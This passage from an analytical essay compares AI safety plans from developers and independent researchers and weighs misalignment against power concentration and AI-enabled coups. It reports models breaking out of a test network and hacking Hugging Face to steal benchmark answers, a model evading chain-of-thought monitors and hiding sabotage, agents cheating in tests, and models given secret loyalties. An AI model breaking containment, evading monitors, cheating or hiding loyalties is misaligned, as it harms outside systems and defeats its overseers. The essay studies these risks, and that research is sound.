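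OpenAI has also brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will therefore mostly examine risks that OpenAI already plans for.

OpenAI's public statements moved closer to its technical work that autumn. Writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the law should require developers to monitor their models for misalignment. Lehane also called for shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and for public rules to reduce the concentration of power, because AI companies now largely set their own rules. This addresses companies' power more specifically than the June plan did, but neither includes a check on a company's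 own leaders.

### Why misuse keeps its place

OpenAI's Astra model shows why developers put so much effort into preventing misuse, even if a misaligned superintelligence would be far worse. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

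A model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, such as OpenAI's Astra, is dangerous in the hands of criminals even if it is otherwise perfectly aligned. Developers can plan for misuse without predicting what goals an AI system might develop, because people who want to break into computers already exist. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

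OpenAI tested how often Astra refuses when people try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also uses automatic filters and investigates suspicious accounts.

The same ability makes misalignment more dangerous. OpenAI names two routes to severe harm from Astra: malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. For the second, it built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that gave a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Developers can therefore use a capability test first designed with human attackers in mind to judge when a misaligned model could do serious damage.

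OpenAI's resilience work is meant to address the risks from other developers' models, which its own safeguards do not cover. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones anybody can download, to approach the abilities of today's best models and become widely available. A developer's technical plan can delay that danger, and Lehane wants defenders to use the time to strengthen critical systems.

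### The risks in the safety frameworks

Developers use safety frameworks to turn these priorities into rules for releasing models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which accompanies its Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its four risk categories are the ones that the EU's code of practice for the most capable models requires developers to assess. The table compares it with the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic replaced its 2025 version in February 2026.

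| Risk | OpenAI (May 2026) | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Under study, with no set threshold | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | Yes, but exploratory | No | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes, as part of loss of control | Yes | Yes |
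| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes, but mostly exploratory | Yes, through the threshold for AI research | Yes, but exploratory |
| Company leaders or governments using AI to gain unchecked power | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |

The companies agree most about weapons, where a test can measure whether a model helps a novice more than existing tools do. They are less settled on misalignment. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control but says that all of them may change substantially, except for the parts about AI that improves itself. In the second tier, a model works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra could evade detection only sometimes, and under instruction, but the safety overview suggests that models are moving in this direction.

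Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with misalignment indirectly. Once a model could do enough AI research by itself, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes this requirement in a comparison of the three frameworks.

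OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation includes campaigns that "undermine democratic processes", so it overlaps with power concentration. But OpenAI applies the framework mainly to its publicly released models. For models used inside the company, it considers only the risk that they evade oversight. The framework therefore wouldn't cover a leader who used an obedient internal model to plan a political takeover.

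These categories may change soon, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

### An Anthropic researcher's checklist

In *The Checklist*, an essay from September 2024, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman tried to explain how a developer gets from today's models to a good outcome, which safety frameworks don't do. The essay is his personal view, not company policy, and he acknowledges that it concentrates on technical research and preventing catastrophes.

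Bowman's essay is organised around transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Bowman thinks that if such AI is possible, developers will probably build it before 2030. The essay's checklist has three stages.

In the first phase, before transformative AI, the developer prepares by working on alignment, learning to contain models that may be trying to cause harm, protecting its weights and research secrets, and creating clear demonstrations of emerging dangers. Bowman also wants people who had no part in making the plans, such as the company's board, to approve the most important decisions.

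The second stage begins when the best models count as transformative but are not yet far beyond human ability. AI does much of the safety research, and people can still roughly follow its work. Before this stage ends, the developer must have "fully, perfectly" solved the central problems of alignment, or an almost equally difficult problem, such as making AI that reliably accepts correction. The stage could end abruptly if AI research speeds up enough.

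The third stage is life after transformative AI, when models are broadly superhuman. Bowman lists no tasks for the developer at this stage and hopes there will be none. By then, governments and other important organisations will probably be heavily involved, and the developer will have made most of its important decisions. If it still has major decisions to make, its main aim should be to pass them to institutions with the wisdom and democratic legitimacy to make them well. Some of those institutions may not exist yet.

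This answer is more explicit than DeepMind's about who should decide after the technical work is done. It is modest for good reason, since a safety researcher at a private company has no mandate to choose the values by which a superhuman system should run the economy or to decide how much say each country gets.

But somebody has to answer these questions, and under the checklist nobody is responsible for preparing the answers. Institutions take years to build, so if the second stage ends suddenly, a developer that has solved alignment may find no legitimate body ready to take over. Its executives would then keep making the decisions by default.

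One detailed reply to Bowman objected that leaving the last stage to governments may achieve less than it seems to, because officials will probably ask the same experts for a plan. Without a plan, a government that takes over well-aligned AI might build far more intelligent systems as fast as it can. The reply proposed stopping for several years at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and making them trustworthy enough that people could rely on their judgement about what to do next.

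According to the same reply, Bowman's checklist schedules protection against the most sophisticated state-backed thieves too late. It comes in the third stage, although models in the second would already speed up AI research and be extremely valuable to steal. If another government stole the weights, Anthropic's careful preparation would no longer determine how the model was used. The reply also expressed doubt that Anthropic's board was independent enough to act as the outside check Bowman wants, since the company's leaders could probably persuade the board to defer to experts who agreed with them.

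## Independent plans that concentrate on misalignment

Bowman's checklist stops once a developer has solved alignment and handed the remaining decisions to someone else. Several researchers outside the companies have also written plans that are mainly about alignment. Some of these plans deliberately leave out other risks, and some cover more risks than their reputation suggests.

### Karnofsky's playbook

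Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) for people who ask what the plan is for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Karnofsky prefers "playbook" to "plan" because a plan suits a task that fails by default, such as starting a company, where several things have to go right. But Karnofsky thinks people might avoid an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries, although the chance of that is nowhere near good enough. To improve the odds, Karnofsky looks for measures that help a little if they partly succeed, help a lot if they fully succeed, and still help if people neglect the others.

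A playbook of this kind can't pass BlueDot's test, which requires a plan to be sufficient. Karnofsky knows that many people think the odds are so poor that only a real plan, not a collection of separate improvements, would be enough. But if Karnofsky is right, insisting on a sufficient plan could lead people to neglect measures that would have helped.

Karnofsky divides the problem into two phases. In the first, developers need to build a safe AI system that is roughly as capable as a person, which could be trivially easy or extremely hard. In the second, somebody knows how to make such systems safe, but others might still deploy dangerous ones. He hopes careful developers and governments will join forces until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. Aligned AI could help with this, so a small lead for the careful side could become a large one.

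The playbook has four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What some success would do | What great success would do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make training more accurate, so that AI systems have few chances to earn rewards by deceiving their supervisors | Produce a technique that is cheap and still works on systems far beyond human ability | AI may pass human ability before anyone has an aligned human-level system to help |
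| Standards and monitoring | Push companies to be more careful, even if the standard is voluntary and easy to evade | Become law, which the United States then enforces abroad | Careless companies may overtake the careful ones |
| A successful, careful AI company | Pay for alignment work and establish good practices that others copy | Gain a lead of several months and use it for automated safety research | Outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will act responsibly |
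| Information security | Make it difficult for a government to steal a powerful model | Contain misaligned systems that are significantly more capable than people, which Karnofsky thinks is somewhat far-fetched | Determined thieves may succeed whatever anyone does |

In Karnofsky's best case for standards, a few companies adopt a voluntary standard, specialists gather around it, and governments copy what already works. Part of this has roughly come true in California, where SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory after they had become an industry practice.

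SB 53 is weaker than the standard Karnofsky used as an example, though, because developers write their own frameworks. Under Karnofsky's standard, a company with a model that could copy itself and survive on its own could not deploy it, or scale up significantly, without strong assurances that it was secure and aligned.

Karnofsky calls helping an AI company the trickiest measure on the list and the one that could do the most harm. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company's leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to stay relevant later. Karnofsky knows of no failsafe way to decide which leaders to trust. Authors who worry about power concentration have much the same concern, but Karnofsky raises it for people deciding whether to help a company. The playbook has no measure that would restrain the leaders.

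Karnofsky also discloses a conflict of interest there. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and she owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The playbook still counts as an independent plan because he was not speaking for a developer, but the tie is relevant to one of its four recommendations, which is to support a careful AI company.

### Hobbhahn's plan for a company in a hurry

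Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and is one of the four outside organisations that OpenAI has since brought in to evaluate its models. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and offers to carry out his plan as long as it delays the company by no more than three months.

Under these conditions, Hobbhahn thinks catastrophe is the default unless the company achieves at least two things. It must protect its weights and research secrets well enough to resist serious attacks by governments. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, either isn't scheming (secretly working towards goals its developers don't want) or is prevented by safeguards from achieving those goals. The company could then use that AI to do something like a century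 of safety research in under a year, and use the results to make the next system safe.

Hobbhahn's preferred defence is to keep building models that reason in readable text, and to monitor that reasoning and the models' actions in detail. He thinks companies should be willing to pay more for readable reasoning, such as twice as much for ordinary uses and up to five times as much for high-stakes ones. If models stop reasoning readably, he thinks the main defence should be AI control, designed on the assumption that the model is scheming. This fallback has since become more important, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the model before it.

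Hobbhahn puts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, lower on the list because breakthroughs may not arrive in time. A safety-first culture is also lower, because Hobbhahn doubts companies can build one in two or three years. Companies that can't should restrict what most employees can do, since they could not rely on those employees' decisions.

The plan depends on several conditions that Hobbhahn names but doesn't plan for, including that company leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first powerful AI for safety research, that no war interferes, and that international governance is good enough. The condition about leaders matters a lot because Hobbhahn expects one or a few American projects to have the most advanced models, protected by the government and the military and closed to the public. The leaders of those projects would have enormous power, and the plan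 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking it.

Some of the security measures would limit insiders anyway. Hobbhahn wants companies to ensure that no employee can retrain a model on a large scale without monitoring. This would also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive who controlled the monitoring could probably still give a model such a loyalty.

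One reader objected that Hobbhahn assumes governments won't react in time and so leaves out work that would make them more likely to react well. The reader's examples include explaining misalignment to senior officials and preparing designs for a joint international project.

### Clymer's plan for a responsible developer

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) has a wider scope. Clymer writes for an imaginary developer, Magma, whose only objective is to reduce the risk of catastrophes on the scale of "AI takeover" and "human takeover". In these, AI systems or people, respectively, disempower sovereign democratic governments. Clymer treats both as equally within Magma's scope because AI could give overwhelming military force to whoever controls it, or gain that force itself.

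Clymer expects AI to automate AI research within three years at most, and thinks that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year. Magma is planning for three possible ends to its own influence:

- It builds AI researchers that are at least as capable and trustworthy as its staff, and lets them finish the work.
- Developers agree on a long pause, of more than about four months. Clymer would always choose this if it seemed achievable.
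- It slows down alone and lets its rivals overtake it, while spending what it has left on safety.

Clymer calls the last option "self-destruction". It makes the most sense for a company that is already falling behind, because it will soon lose its influence anyway. One reader doubted this would work, guessing that the rest of the industry would ignore a trailing company that shut down but might listen if the leader did. Another replied that the company should spend all its remaining assets on safety research and lobbying instead of closing.

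Clymer would have Magma improve its models at almost full speed until AI makes AI software research about three times faster. Clymer admits this "sure sounds reckless", but thinks that better models would help Magma do safety research, demonstrate the dangers and influence governments, and that models at this stage are probably not capable enough to pose much extreme risk. Clymer would spend most of the safety budget on preparing for later systems. Eight months in which AI makes safety research ten times faster would yield more than six years of progress, but only if people already know how to get reliable work out of the AI and how to check it.

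Clymer also includes two subjects more typical of developers' public plans. Magma might share the benefits of AI, though mainly as a bargaining tool to persuade others to race less or to limit the spread of dangerous models. It might also help society defend itself, for example against new weapons or rogue AI agents on the internet. OpenAI wants society to start building such defences now. Clymer gives this preparation a low priority, arguing that only similarly capable AI could stop the most dangerous systems, and that this AI could develop the defences itself. That may be true of superhuman systems, but hospitals could need defences against criminals using weaker models as early as next year.

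Clymer's plan does less about human takeover than its scope suggests. Strong security would make it harder for a foreign government to steal Magma's models and use them. But Clymer assumes that Magma's own leaders are responsible, so the plan needs no way to stop them from taking over. A real company that adopted the plan would be making the same assumption about its own leaders.

### A checklist and a definition of success

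The checklist of what AI companies should do is also for companies that already intend to act responsibly. It calls on each developer to plan for what follows a safe AGI. Its first item is the ability to introduce extreme security quickly, for instance within three months, before AI can massively speed up research. It also covers scheming by models that a company uses internally, and it recommends outside auditors.

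The checklist has more specific measures against misuse than the other independent plans. It calls for companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and to keep those abilities from the public by blocking suspicious requests and identifying suspicious users. But the checklist expresses less confidence about misuse prevention than about most other items, on the grounds that misuse can have good indirect effects, presumably because a limited attack could alert people to greater dangers.

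The checklist gives solving AI safety and then handing decisions to a democratic process as an example of a bad plan. The author expects a full solution to take years after superintelligence becomes possible, and somebody else would probably build superintelligence in the meantime. The author prefers an approach largely from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Developers would first build AI that can replace the best human scientists and people can trust enough to defer to, and only then attempt anything far more capable. This might take five to ten years. To gain that time, the company would try to convince the US government to stop everyone from building superintelligence too early.

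One series of essays on the alignment problem similarly defines success as avoiding the bad kinds of AI takeover while building superintelligent agents and getting the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. People can also avoid the problem by not building such agents. But then they must either prevent anyone from ever building one or solve the problem later, so a pause alone is not a complete plan.

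### How narrow the plans are

| Plan | What it asks for | Stated scope | Misuse | Power concentration | Societal adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Alignment research, standards, a careful AI company and security | Misaligned AI | Mainly through theft of models | A doubt about company leaders, with no measure against it | No |
| Hobbhahn | Security, monitoring and control within a three-month delay | The worst outcomes, if AGI comes soon | Theft of models, and tests for abilities such as hacking | Assumes trustworthy leaders, but restricts employees | No |
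| Clymer | Fast development at first, preparation, and a pause if possible | Takeover by AI or by people | Theft of models, and defences against new weapons | Within scope, but no check on the company's own leaders | Some defences; benefit sharing as a bargaining tool |
| Checklist for AI companies | Quick access to extreme security, safeguards against scheming, audits and a plan for AGI | Safety measures that one responsible company can take alone | Yes, though the author has doubts | Not among the main measures | Not among the main measures |

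All four plans address theft of the model weights, which gives some protection against misuse even where that isn't their purpose. None has a policy for people who lose their jobs. The plans differ most on power. Clymer names human takeover as a danger, while Hobbhahn treats the conduct of company leaders as an assumption.

### The case for putting misalignment first

Misaligned AI could do permanent harm. Voters can replace a government that handles unemployment badly, but if AI systems take control and resist correction, people may not get another chance to fix the mistake, and their plans for jobs or public services would no longer matter. Clymer considers this danger plausible enough to outweigh most ordinary considerations of cost and benefit.

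Authors who hold this view also expect trustworthy AI to help with the remaining problems. Karnofsky would use it to develop better standards and ways of enforcing them. Clymer thinks Magma only needs to create an AI researcher that can take over the work on safe superhuman AI and finish it as well as people could have. If so, a year of human effort on a later problem might be worth much less than a year spent making the first such researcher trustworthy.

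There are also practical reasons to concentrate on misalignment. The few people who can find out whether a model is scheming are unlikely to be the best people to design a tax system. Karnofsky suggests that most people choose among the measures by personal fit. A short list of measures is also easier to carry out. Hobbhahn thinks companies probably can't meet the highest security standard within two or three years, so adding demands could lead them to neglect the essential ones.

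These are good reasons for many researchers to specialise in misalignment. They are weaker reasons for a company or government to plan for nothing else, since it has other staff who could work on other risks. The argument from permanence also applies to human takeover, because a small group with obedient AI and overwhelming military force might be just as hard to remove as a misaligned AI. Clymer accepts this by including it. Anyone who puts misalignment first because it is irreversible therefore needs a further reason to leave human takeover out.

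The second argument depends on who has the trustworthy AI. An AI system that reliably does what its operators want will help address the risk of concentrated power only if they want it to.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The plans by Karnofsky, Hobbhahn and Clymer all predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can attack software. To find the limits of the models' ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

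The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions. They broke into its systems, in one case by combining stolen credentials with more unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its production database.

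OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so their hacking it looks like misalignment by DeepMind's definition. But the models' aim was very limited. OpenAI believes they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and describes a search for test answers, with no sign of an attempt to gain lasting power.

Karnofsky's reason for wanting more accurate training fits this case well. If a model can earn rewards by fooling whoever grades it, it may learn to pursue the reward instead of what its developers intended. Apollo Research and OpenAI have since found some evidence for this in models that had received no safety training. When what the grader wanted conflicted with what the user or developer wanted, versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. This shows that longer training can strengthen the tendency, though it doesn't prove what caused the break-in.

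The incident also supports one side of an argument from 2023. A commenter on Karnofsky's playbook was not worried about AI "escaping" in the near future, and thought governments should regulate the deployment of AI rather than its training. The reply was that companies would probably keep AI behind security with plenty of holes, some of them easier for an AI to find than for a person. The two OpenAI models in the incident found such a hole before the company had deployed the more capable one.

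Hobbhahn called the incident "an important wake-up call" about loss of control and security at AI companies (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. The employee said OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default.

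Eighteen months earlier, Hobbhahn had recommended that companies prioritize monitoring the agents they use internally over monitoring ordinary chatbots. The advice was right, and OpenAI had not applied it where it turned out to matter most. This supports the choice of subject, but it weakens the case that companies will act on a short list of recommendations. Some of the missing safeguards were not specific to AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

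OpenAI did not have to tell anyone about the break-in. According to Booth, SB 53 and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, require companies to report a safety incident only if it threatens dozens of casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but it was changed after lobbying by companies including OpenAI. If so, the political influence of AI companies is already a problem for plans that deal only with misalignment. For example, one of Karnofsky's four measures is standards and monitoring, which won't work if the companies they restrict can weaken them.

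A commenter in the same 2023 discussion argued that people should expect to learn from accidents. Except in a very fast takeoff, the commenter wrote, disasters should come before an irrecoverable catastrophe, just as the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to arms control that has so far helped prevent a full nuclear war. OpenAI responded to the break-in by briefly pausing some training in August and tightening its controls, but this did not prevent the smaller breach of September 20.

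### Cheating rates in 2026

Tests suggest that developers can greatly reduce less dramatic cheating. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results for AI agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

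The lowest rate is encouraging for those who, like Karnofsky, hope the first powerful systems might be fairly easy to align. But if a company ran 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, and 0.8% cheated, it would have 80 cheating agents to find. The tests are also weak evidence about scheming, because a model that rarely cheats may have better goals, or it may recognise tests or hide its cheating, as Astra sometimes hid sabotage under instruction.

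The gap between models matters most for Karnofsky's second phase. One developer has reduced cheating to under 1% of runs, while another still has a model that cheats in half of them. Alignment research at the most careful company therefore won't be enough unless the others adopt what it learns or are made to. Making them adopt it takes agreements, laws and enforcement. Hobbhahn assumes these will not change much, and Clymer treats them as one of several things a developer might work on.

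### Faster technology without better judgement

A commenter on Karnofsky's playbook described how things could go wrong even after its first phase succeeds. Developers might build aligned AI with roughly human abilities that turns out to be much better at making AI more capable than at alignment research or helping people cooperate. Each new generation would then arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. The same could happen with other technologies, with AI creating new chances to make serious mistakes faster than it helped people gain the wisdom to avoid them.

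The commenter thought that such other risks from AI add up to more than misalignment, and proposed research on making AI better at philosophy. Another reader thought that most conflicts arise because people believe they are competing for limited resources, so they need economic growth and mutually beneficial deals more than wisdom. The commenter answered that many wars are at least as much about ideology as about resources. Europe's trade with Russia did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, and the risk of war over Taiwan has grown since 1980 even though trade has grown too.

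Karnofsky, who wrote the playbook, agreed that this was a major concern. The playbook focused on misalignment because readers of that forum did, Karnofsky explained, and adapted versions of its four measures could also help with the wider problem.

AI is likely to improve unevenly because training favours abilities with quick, measurable results, including much of AI research. A developer can check automatically whether a program runs faster or whether an attack on a computer succeeds, and can train a model on the result. Advice about a treaty is harder to check, and decades may pass before it is clear whether the advice was wise.

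Later work partly takes this into account. Clymer would let AI take over Magma's research only if it at least matched people in "wisdom", including in foreseeing how its work would affect society. The checklist calls for AI that people can consult on difficult questions of judgement, such as what to do about AI itself. Neither explains how to test an AI's wisdom or judgement.

The objection also affects the argument that other problems can wait, because people would need time to tackle them. Karnofsky thought there might be only months between AI with roughly human abilities and far more capable systems, and Clymer's plan allows for about a year. The checklist puts the time needed to build AI that deserves such trust at five to ten years. Without an agreement to slow down, developers would reach superintelligence long before they had the trustworthy AI advisers that were supposed to help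 with the other problems.

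## The case for planning against power concentration in AI companies

Hobbhahn's and Clymer's plans work only if the people who run AI companies are trustworthy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what could happen if those people are not. They wrote the paper for Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues argue that a handful of people or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy, if they had AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials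 are the most likely to try.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the dictator loses power. Davidson and colleagues argue that this dependence spreads power through society, and that AI able to do all of these jobs would end that dependence.

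The need for workers also limits anyone who wants to do something very large. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such a project has to convince its workers that it is good, or at least acceptable, but someone with an AI workforce could skip that step.

History supports this argument only in part. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. AI could replace the few active supporters a coup needs and make resistance look hopeless to everyone else. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, so the case for worrying about coups there rests mainly on reasoning about what AI could replace.

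### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to dangerous abilities.

A loyal AI workforce would be most dangerous in the armed forces. If autonomous weapons and robots replaced all soldiers, they could all obey one person, and no soldier would be left to refuse an unlawful order. Armed forces will probably be cautious, but competition with other countries could easily push them to adopt such systems before safeguards are ready. A powerful head of state might also insist that military AI put the leader's commands first, even if the law forbade it.

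Loyal AI in the civil service could also lead to a coup, though more slowly. It would make surveillance, censorship and propaganda much easier, and a leader could use it to target political opponents. After a coup, strikes might achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped, so they would not depend on them as past dictators depended on their generals.

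Like a spy, an AI system with a secret loyalty appears to put the law and the public good first while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. But a human spy is only one person, whereas an organisation might derive its whole AI workforce from a few models, so compromising those few would compromise the whole workforce. Military robots with a secret loyalty might pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Government officials or foreign adversaries could try to insert a secret loyalty, but Davidson and colleagues see leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk.

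Exclusive access to superhuman AI would give a few senior people in a company or government abilities that nobody else has. They could use better strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually until a coup became feasible. The danger comes mostly from the gap between their abilities and everyone else's, because a court, newspaper or rival with similar AI would be more likely to notice what they were doing.

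### What an intelligence explosion would change

All of these dangers would be greater if one company had an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

The company would probably need fewer and fewer human researchers. Today, an executive who wanted to misuse a model would need help from engineers, any of whom could object, resign or alert the authorities. If AIs did the engineering, the executive might not need any human help.

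The same executive could order that workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her, without any other person knowing. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the models it helped design, until governments and armed forces were using some of these loyal models. 80,000 Hours adds that such loyalties would be especially hard for outsiders to detect if the company's AI was much more sophisticated than their own.

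The company could also pull far ahead of its rivals, as Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, which makes their products fairly interchangeable. But a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

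### Could one company overpower a nation?

Cotra expects people to rely more and more on AI for protection against AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and fix software flaws that other people's AI could exploit. Eventually, every country's armed forces may depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI.

This could work as long as attackers and defenders have similar AI systems. But if one company's AI were far more powerful than any other, neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could defend against it. If that company were Anthropic, people who needed protection from its model, Claude, might have to "rely entirely on Claude" to provide it.

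The leading company could turn this position into power whether or not it sold its best AI. If it sold that AI, the police and the armed forces would come to depend on the company. Cotra compares a government run by AI loyal to the company or its chief executive to one run by foreign double agents. If the company kept its best AI to itself, it might be able to develop weapons advanced enough to threaten the US military.

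Cotra says both possibilities depend on how fast AI improves once it automates AI research. If progress is slow enough, rivals can catch up before the gap becomes dangerous. Weapons also require factories, materials and tests, which take time and are harder to hide than software. The company would therefore need either a very large lead or a government that failed to notice for quite a while.

### Power without a coup

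A small group might be able to gain power without a coup. Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, written in April 2025 and updated that December, describes two other forces that could concentrate power.

One way AI companies could gain power is through wealth. Democratic governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthier and happier people are more productive and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue instead, that reason would disappear, and the government might mainly serve the companies. At the extreme, a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the rest of the world until it owned nearly everything. 80,000 Hours thinks many complications make this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

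Interference with what people know could also concentrate power in AI companies. As people come to depend on AI for advice, that advice might subtly favour the company that built the system, even if nobody intended it to. Someone with superior AI could also run a separate lobbying campaign aimed at each member of Congress. It is unclear how well this would work, since people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion.

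80,000 Hours uses a story about a fictional company, Apex AI, to show how these forces could combine. In 2029 Apex starts an intelligence explosion. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president later proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives of Apex and the company it merged with could seize control openly, but they don't need to because their AI drafts most of the council's proposals and evaluates the options. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a similar future in which Americans keep voting and getting richer while a few oligarchs make the important decisions.

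Rules against coups would probably not stop Apex. A model can refuse to help someone hack a government, but in the story the executives gain power through thousands of risk assessments and recommendations that each look like ordinary work. To notice the pattern, somebody would have to compare the advice with an independent system's advice, which is hard if one company's AI runs everything.

### Remedies, and what a developer could adopt now

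Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. 80,000 Hours' longer list includes tighter security inside companies, better protection for whistleblowers, and data centres in democracies outside the United States.

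A developer could write several of these measures into its own plan today.

| Measure | What it would help prevent | What a developer could do today |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use | Leaders using AI to gain power for themselves | Publish rules that bind its own executives and its government customers, and train models to refuse orders that break them |
| Audits for secret loyalties | A hidden loyalty passing from one model to the next | Have outsiders audit each model before employees start to rely on it |
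| Tighter internal security | One person secretly changing a model's training | Require several people to approve any change, and keep records that executives cannot delete |
| Access for several parties | A few people having abilities that nobody else can match | Let auditors and legislators use its most capable models, even before release |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Executives silencing employees who object | Promise not to punish employees who take concerns to the authorities |
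| Several suppliers for critical government systems | One company controlling the AI that a government depends on | Refuse exclusive contracts, though the choice of suppliers belongs to governments |

The rules are the easiest place to start, because a developer needs no new law or scientific discovery to declare that its models will not help anyone, including its chief executive, seize power. Davidson and colleagues propose rules for military, cyber and AI research abilities, and for general strategic work. The rules for AI research are particularly important because each generation of AI may help build the next.

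Someone who can make a rule can usually change it, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient. A developer's rules would be more useful if changing them required the consent of someone the chief executive could not dismiss, or at least if outsiders would find out about the change.

Audits fit well with work that developers already do. A secretly loyal model looks much like a scheming one to everyone except the person who arranged the loyalty, since both hide their goals. Methods for detecting scheming may therefore also help to detect secret loyalties. OpenAI already has four outside organisations examining its models' alignment and could ask them to look for loyalty to particular people too. But even rigorous testing might miss a secret loyalty. The auditors would also need to report to someone other than the chief executive, who is one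 of the people they would be investigating.

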